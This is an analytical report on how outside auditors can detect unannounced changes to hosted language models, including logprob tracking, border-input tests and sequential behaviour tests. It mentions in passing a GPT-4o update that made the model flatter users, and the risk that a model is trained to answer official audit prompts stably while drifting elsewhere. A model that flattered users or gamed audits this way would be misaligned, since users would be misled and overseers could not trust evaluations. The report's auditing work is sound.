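OpenAI or Anthropic could publish a hash of a model's weights without revealing them, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. If every response carried separate codes for the weights, the system prompt and the filter settings, an auditor whose results changed could see which part to investigate. A provider could then hide a change only by returning a false code, which would be much more serious than leaving an entry out of a changelog.

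### Can auditors lawfully test these models?

Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers' terms of use restrict benchmarking, the systematic testing and comparison of models. Only Cohere does so explicitly, by forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead prohibit using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking.

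The count of six companies out of nine probably overstates the risk to university researchers. A researcher who measures how often a model refuses questions about abortion, for example, is not building a competitor to ChatGPT. OpenAI and Google gave Cen and colleagues research credits for their election study, although both companies are among the six. The main example of enforcement involves two competitors. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports gave benchmarking as one of the concerns.

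Explicit bans are harder to dismiss. Together AI, which Facchini used to test DeepSeek-V3.1, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking". It is unclear whether this covers all benchmarking or only competitive benchmarking, and a cautious university lawyer might read it either way.

This kind of uncertainty is worse for a longitudinal audit than for a single one. A researcher who tests once already has the data when the company sees the results, but one who publishes after every round needs the company to keep tolerating the work, because a closed account would end the series.

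Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. A ban on commercial purposes could exclude NewsGuard, and testers should notify the provider only after testing, so that it cannot single out their requests.

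### Updates that the companies' own tests missed

Companies cannot announce a change in behaviour that they have not noticed. OpenAI describes one such case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Between May 2024 and that update, the company made five major changes to the model's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, all under the same name.

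The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to rely on the favourable test results and user response.

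The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who tested ChatGPT on the Wednesday before the release, then on Saturday, Monday morning and the following Wednesday, could therefore have measured the old model, the new model, the new model with the changed system prompt, and the old model again, all under the label "GPT-4o".

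OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to announce future updates, including subtle ones, and to describe their known limitations. It did not promise to identify the snapshot behind the chatbot, and still did not do so when Abraham and Bucknall scored it.

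In April 2024, Anthropic employee Jason Clinton responded to complaints about Claude 3 by explaining that every server loaded the same unchanging file, in a comment quoted by Willison (2024). He could see no way for the model's behaviour to drift. Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 came from the infrastructure around the models, and they show how behaviour can drift even if the file never changes.

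One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. It began on 5 August and worsened at the end of the month, according to *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on Anthropic's status page. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's report on Anthropic's later account. A second bug corrupted the text that some models produced, and a third, a compiler fault, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

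Anthropic wrote that its own tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted by Willison). One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a test task. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations that users had not reported. An outside auditor has an advantage here, because they can keep every prompt and answer and send the company dated examples.

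Detecting the fault from outside would still have been difficult, because a fault can be obvious to the few users it affects badly but barely change an average score. Suppose correctly routed requests scored 90% on some test and misrouted ones 70%. With 16% misrouted, the average would fall by only 3.2 points. By Kaplan's standard, an auditor would need about 1,600 questions before the fault and another 1,600 during it for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and would have to send the entire second set during the worst hour.

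Anthropic also explained its problems in stages. On 29 August it acknowledged a problem with Opus 4.1 that had lasted 56.5 hours, according to Willison (2025). The status page gave the dates of the Sonnet 4 bug only on 9 September, five weeks after the bug began. On 12 September the company added Opus 3 to the affected models, and it published a full account on 17 September. An auditor who checked the status page in late August and found nothing about Sonnet 4 could have wrongly treated that month's results as normal.

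Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It told users in the program, but restored the old setting on 7 April after they objected.
- On 26 March it began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful. The fix took until 10 April.
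- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt limiting most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one of them, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

None of this affected the API. While Claude Code users were getting worse answers that spring, a researcher testing the same Claude models through the API every day could have correctly reported that they were stable. In both years, Anthropic said user reports had helped it find the faults.

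### Why companies make changes without notice

Some updates go unannounced because the company considers them too small to mention, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Others are meant to save money or time without affecting the answers, so the company sees them as routine maintenance that doesn't need announcing. Anthropic explained in its notice about Opus 4.1, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), that it often makes changes to improve efficiency and throughput, and always intends to keep the same quality.

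Updates can also be good for users. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, by the commentator tairc, lists corrected defects, stronger safeguards and better reliability among the reasons for them. Fixing a dangerous fault matters more than keeping an auditor's results comparable. Abraham and Bucknall add that providers have self-interested reasons to avoid disclosure rules, which would cost them money, expose them to more audits and remove some of the freedom that silent updates give them.

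These reasons explain why a company might not describe every change in detail, but they are weaker reasons for not publishing a date. A provider may want to keep a safety filter's rules secret so that people cannot get around them, but an entry reading "safety filter changed, 18 August" would reveal little. Such an entry would have been enough for Dai and colleagues to decide whether to look for a technical cause behind GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel.

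Without such entries, customers have to check for themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that a company using a hosted model should write down what the model must do, test each kind of risk separately, and block an update that fails. For example, a company whose program passes customer data to another program might block an update if any answer is incorrectly formatted, even if the new model is better on average.

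This works when the customer can choose between snapshots. With a silent update, the provider has already made the switch, so the customer can only change the prompt or move to another model. Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. In one case, Sonnet 4's database function passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suggest a silent infrastructure change as the cause, but repeated runs of identical prompts also produced both passes and failures, so ordinary non-determinism explains the result just as well.

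They also write that GPT-4's code stopped running in 2023 "without any version change", but the study that reported the problem compared two dated snapshots. OpenAI had labelled the update clearly but documented its effects poorly. A customer who stayed on the March snapshot would have avoided the change until OpenAI retired that version.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

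Companies that sign the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commit to keeping their documentation of each model up to date, so a signatory that retrains a model has to revise its records. The EU AI Act requires providers to give these records to regulators on request and to companies that build products on the model, but not to publish them, so an independent auditor may never see the revision. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift towards non-public disclosure in laws and voluntary commitments.

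Providers of models that could cause harm on a very large scale, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have further obligations. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life, and its signatories recognise the importance of continuously checking that their safeguards work. The chapter applies to models rather than to the AI systems built around them, although signatories must also consider the surrounding system when they assess a model's risks.

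The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address when a changed model counts as a new one. As the law firm Orrick reads them in its summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), later changes by the original provider never create a new model but belong to the life cycle of the old one. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this threshold as high enough to exclude most modifications.

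OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o would all have counted as one model under this approach. That makes sense for assigning legal responsibility, since it prevents OpenAI from escaping its duties by calling an update a new product. But it is of little use to an auditor, who needs to know that the March and May versions behave differently. The amount of computation used for an update is also a poor guide to how much behaviour changes. Anthropic's 100-word limit required no training, yet it made Claude worse at programming.

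### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall object that legal terms such as "material change" rarely come with a measurable threshold. They propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a marked change in refusals on fixed safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
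| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move further than a set limit | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, document search, routing, tools, computation per answer, or the way the model divides text into tokens | Log the change and disclose it within a fixed period |

The component trigger would help auditors most, because it does not depend on the company noticing any effect. Anthropic knew in March 2026 that it had changed how Claude Code handled old reasoning, but it did not know that the change had made Claude forgetful. A public log of the change would have given users and auditors a date to start from. The trigger would also have covered changes to the system prompt and the default amount of reasoning.

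Abraham and Bucknall's list of examples should also include the software that runs the model on its chips, where one of the 2025 faults occurred. Retraining falls under the other two triggers, which only work if the provider runs the right tests. OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 update looked good, so the capability trigger might not have fired. The drift trigger could have, but only if the tests included prompts in which users shared doubts, anger or risky plans.

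Any threshold also has to be larger than the noise. GPT-5's refusals in AI Watchman rose by about half between two complete rounds, and chance may account for much of that. A rule that required a full evaluation whenever refusals rose by a third would trigger expensive, unnecessary evaluations unless the provider repeated each prompt enough times to estimate that prompt's refusal rate. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave the calibration to others.

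They expect providers to resist, and point out that makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have to report changes and repeat some of their tests. They also warn that a provider could train its model to give stable answers to the official prompts while its other answers drifted. Changing the prompts regularly would make this harder, but it would bring back the difficulty with NewsGuard's changing claims. Keeping most prompts fixed and private, and replacing a few in each round, would be better. The provider could still see the prompts sent through its API, so auditors would need to send them from ordinary accounts, mixed in with other requests.

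## Cheap change detection through token probabilities

When providers do not disclose their changes, auditors have to find them by testing often, which is expensive. In 2025 Jacob Phillips published the code for DailyBench, which ran a short set of standard tests on five language models four times a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Phillips stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Each run on one model cost only about 25 cents, and the 2024 election study spent about 80 times as much per day as DailyBench, but a year of DailyBench would still have cost about $1,800.

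Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to tell whether a model has changed. DailyBench measured how well the models answered, which takes many questions. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is the same as it was yesterday can often find out from one token of output.

### A single letter every hour

The auditor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities, or logprobs, of the 5 to 20 most likely first tokens. A logprob is the natural logarithm of a probability, so a token with a 61% chance has a logprob of about −0.5. The auditor records the logprobs and ignores the returned token.

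The method can detect changes unrelated to the letter "x" because fine-tuning a model or compressing its weights usually alters nearly all of them, which slightly shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. Most of these shifts are too small to affect the text. A token whose probability falls from 61% to 55% is still the most likely, so a model at temperature zero will output it both times.

Logprobs also fluctuate when nothing has changed, because batches vary and successive requests may go to different chips. The auditor therefore repeats the request, averages each token's logprob over each of two periods, and compares the averages. The test statistic, S, is the average size of the difference:

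S = (|difference for token 1| + |difference for token 2| + …) / number of tokens

When a token is missing from a response because it fell outside the top 20, the researchers give it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true logprob cannot be higher.

This example uses invented numbers, with two tokens and four requests a day:

| Invented logprobs | Token "X" | Token "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
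| Monday's requests | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 |
| Monday's average | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Tuesday's requests | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98, −1.00 |
| Tuesday's average | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for one token and 0.20 for the other, so S is 0.15. A permutation test checks whether that is more than noise. It shuffles the eight responses, splits them into two groups of four, and recalculates S. If the model did not change, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are arbitrary, and shuffled groups should often differ as much as the real ones. Of the 70 possible splits, only the real one and the same split with the groups swapped give an S as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With more responses, there are too many splits to try them all, so the test uses a random sample of them.

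An auditor without logprobs would have to count how often the model chose "X". In this example, that would be 61% of the time on Monday and 55% on Tuesday. By Kaplan's standard, the auditor would need about 1,100 responses on each day to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

### Testing the method on known changes

To find out how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model. Some copies receive between 1 and 512 steps of fine-tuning on real conversations, some lose between a thousandth and all of their weights, and some have random noise added. The researchers applied it to five models with up to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 copies. They also mixed their prompts with other users' requests, so the logprobs would fluctuate as they do in a real service.

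Two methods that use only text served as baselines for logprob tracking. One asks the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares its accuracy on each over time, much as the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. The other, model equality testing, collects two sets of 50-token responses to 25 prompts and measures how much they differ, position by position.

The researchers scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of real changes a method catches against its false alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. The AUC is also the probability that the test statistic is larger when a model is compared with an altered copy than when it is compared with itself. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

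| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Tokens per comparison | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | 48 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | about 220,000 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | about 49,000 | $146 |

Logprob tracking was only slightly more accurate overall than the algebra questions, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Its advantage was clearer for small changes. When the researchers deleted model weights, logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with just a thousandth of the weights removed. The algebra questions reached that level only when a sixteenth were removed, and model equality testing only when half were.

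All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. TinyChange includes only changes to the weights, so these results do not show how well logprob tracking detects a new system prompt, filter or router.

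The researchers calculated the yearly costs by assuming that the auditor sends each prompt once an hour. Each comparison in the laboratory used ten responses from each version, so an auditor would need ten hours after a change to collect that many. The researchers also assumed that GPT-4.1 cost $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At OpenAI's normal prices of $2 and $8, a year of logprob tracking would cost about $0.09.

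### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then used logprob tracking on 189 endpoints for over four months in 2025. An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider. They sent "x" to each endpoint every hour and found 37 suspected changes:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
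| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius AI | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The researchers could not confirm most of these changes, so they set a very strict rule for raising an alarm. Every hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that the listed tokens became more or less likely by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The invented change above, with an S of 0.15, would have been far below this threshold. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory, but the field data cannot rule out changes that small.

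If OpenAI's endpoints had changed at the average rate for all the providers, they would have had about six changes. Finding none is some evidence that OpenAI's service was more stable than most, at least in terms of large, sudden changes. Finding none at DeepSeek is very weak evidence of stability, because the data cover only one endpoint for about five weeks.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the researchers monitored more of them. If the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure were all closed models and the rest were all open-weight, an open-weight endpoint changed about 1.1 times a year on average and a closed one about 0.3 times. Unlike a downloaded model, a hosted one can change because the host can compress it, install new software or replace it.

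The alarms do not show what changed or whether it mattered. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. On a Crusoe endpoint running DeepSeek-R1, a different token became the most likely one. This seems more serious, but an auditor cannot tell from a different first response to "x" whether the model became worse at medicine or more likely to refuse questions about abortion.

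The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

### When providers withhold log probabilities

Logprob tracking works on a minority of endpoints. The researchers tried every endpoint listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs.

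Companies have a security reason to withhold logprobs, since earlier research used them to recover part of a commercial model's weights. That reason does not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to return logprobs at least for those models and others that are not among the most advanced. Chauvin also asks providers to disclose every change to models or infrastructure, including small ones, so that users can check whether it affects them.

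A provider can also make the test more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Even so, an hourly request for 16 tokens would cost a little over $1 a year at normal prices.

Deliberate evasion would be a bigger problem. Few real users send a lone "x" every hour, so a provider could recognise the request and return stored logprobs. Longer, more varied prompts would be harder to spot and would still cost little. They might also detect changes slightly better, since the longest prompt in the laboratory tests, at 33 tokens, had an AUC about one percentage point higher than "x".

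### Detecting changes from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that removes the need for logprobs. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token.

The researchers call such prompts border inputs. Suppose a model has only two candidate tokens and their logprobs differ by g. At temperature T, it picks the more likely one with this probability:

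1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the tokens are tied, g is zero and each appears half the time. If an update makes one token slightly more likely, raising g to 0.01, that token's share at a temperature of 1 rises to 50.2%, a change that would take an enormous number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to 99.995%, so a few requests are enough. If one token had been far ahead, the model would have picked it every time both before and after the update. The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change in the model grows without limit relative to the noise for nearly every such change when the prompt produces a tie, and disappears when one token is clearly ahead.

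The auditor finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one response. The researchers found at least one border input for about three-quarters of 131 endpoints. The auditor then records 50 responses to each of five border inputs, and later needs only three new responses to each to check for a change. If an input used to produce two different tokens and now produces only one, the model has probably changed.

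On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly monitoring that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's redirect of the smaller Mistral model to its successor, which the company's changelog dates to 29 January 2026. This confirms that B3IT can detect a real change in a commercial service, although replacing the whole model is about the easiest change to detect.

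B3IT may be less useful for the leading models of late 2026. It needs a temperature at or near zero, which auditors can no longer set on some models. The survey of 131 endpoints also left out any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, a limit that excludes most flagship models.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that does not need a low temperature. It uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so the auditor does not have to search for border inputs or replace them after a change. But each check takes 800 short requests, compared with 15 for B3IT. In laboratory tests, it detected new models, new software and compressed weights at the next check, with no false alarms. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

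The system also detected one of the few changes that a provider has explained. In December 2025 it flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A month earlier, nearly every check of one Kimi K2 model at another host, DeepInfra, had detected a change, while checks of the same model at Moonshot, its developer, had detected none. An auditor who tested Kimi K2 only through DeepInfra could easily have attributed the host's instability to the model.

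### A test for changes that matter

Switching hardware may have no effect that users would notice. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that ignores small changes and measures only a chosen behaviour. The auditor sends the same prompts to the old and new versions of a model, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The test then checks whether the two sets of scores differ by more than a tolerance, ε, which the auditor sets in advance.

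The test works like a series of bets that the scores differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network, trained on the earlier answers, places each bet by converting the old and new scores into two numbers, a and b. Wealth is then multiplied by:

(1 + a − b) / e^ε

If the model has not changed, no betting strategy can be expected to make money. The test raises an alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

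As an invented example, suppose a − b is always 0.2. With ε at zero, each prompt multiplies wealth by 1.2, and wealth passes 20 after 17 prompts. With ε at 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.09 and the alarm sounds after 37 prompts. With ε at 0.2, wealth shrinks and the alarm never sounds, because the difference is within the tolerance.

This design suits a longitudinal audit because the 5% limit on false alarms applies to the whole series, however often the auditor checks. With ordinary, independent weekly tests at the usual 5% threshold, an auditor would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

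Richter and colleagues tried their test on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose safety training they had removed in stages. The test usually needed hundreds of prompts to detect a change. For the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, it detected almost 80% of the changes within 2,000 prompts. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

This method is far more expensive than sending "x". An auditor following a model alias must also save enough answers before the model changes. The researchers scored toxicity with Perspective API, whose scores have drifted in the past, so an auditor should score the old and new answers at the same time.

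### Did GPT-4.1 change in August 2025?

AI Watchman found that GPT-4.1 refused more pages about Israel on 1 September 2025 than on 18 August, and more about abortion a week later, but Chauvin and colleagues detected no change on any OpenAI endpoint in their field data.

The two projects almost certainly tested GPT-4.1 at the same time. Chauvin and colleagues published two weeks of its logprobs from August 2025. They also dated the start of OpenAI's 16-token rule for GPT-4.1, on 24 September, to within an hour, which suggests that their hourly requests were still running. But they sent live requests, at least partly through OpenRouter, while Dai and colleagues used OpenAI's batch service, and OpenAI could have changed one without the other. The comparison also does not cover GPT-5, which Chauvin and colleagues do not mention among the models that returned logprobs.

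The simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1 did not change and the refusals rose by chance. AI Watchman makes only one request per page, so its data cannot rule this out. A change in AI Watchman itself is less likely to be the cause, because its new rule for retrying refusals took effect on 15 August, before both rounds in the Israel comparison.

OpenAI could also have changed something outside the model. A filter for sensitive topics would never react to "x". However, GPT-4.1 always refused in ordinary sentences, not with error codes, so a separate filter that blocks requests does not explain the refusals very well. A new system prompt for all requests would probably have shifted the logprobs for "x", although perhaps not enough to be detected. An instruction added only to requests on certain subjects would not have shifted them, and neither would a change in how the service handles long texts.

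The remaining possibility is that the model changed without triggering the alarm. A light round of fine-tuning could make GPT-4.1 more cautious about a few subjects while barely affecting its response to "x". A larger update could also go undetected if OpenAI introduced it slowly, because the alarm compares each day's logprobs only with those from the day before. If an update moved the logprobs by a total of 3 over ten equal daily steps, each comparison would show a difference of only about 0.3.

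The lack of an alarm is stronger evidence against a relevant update if the method would have caught a larger share of such updates. If it would have caught half of them, the lack of an alarm halves the odds that one took place. That makes chance the most likely explanation for the Israel result, which was already weak. The abortion result remains harder to explain, because in the reruns GPT-4.1 usually refused a page that it had never refused before.

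Chauvin and colleagues could investigate further without sending new requests by comparing GPT-4.1's saved logprobs from the two weeks before 18 August with those from the two weeks after 1 September. This comparison would be much more sensitive than their daily alarm. They would also need to compare other pairs of two-week periods to learn how much the logprobs normally drift.

Auditors could request logprobs directly for the prompts they care about. GPT-4.1's refusals often begin with words such as "I'm sorry", while its copies of an article begin with the article's first words. If AI Watchman sent the article on anti-abortion movements and requested the logprobs of the first token, a single response would give a rough estimate of the refusal rate, which took 100 attempts to measure. Doing this once for every article would cost about $38 at GPT-4.1's normal price, less than the $55 the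 team paid for a round of full answers at a discount. This method would still miss cases where the model starts copying an article but doesn't finish.
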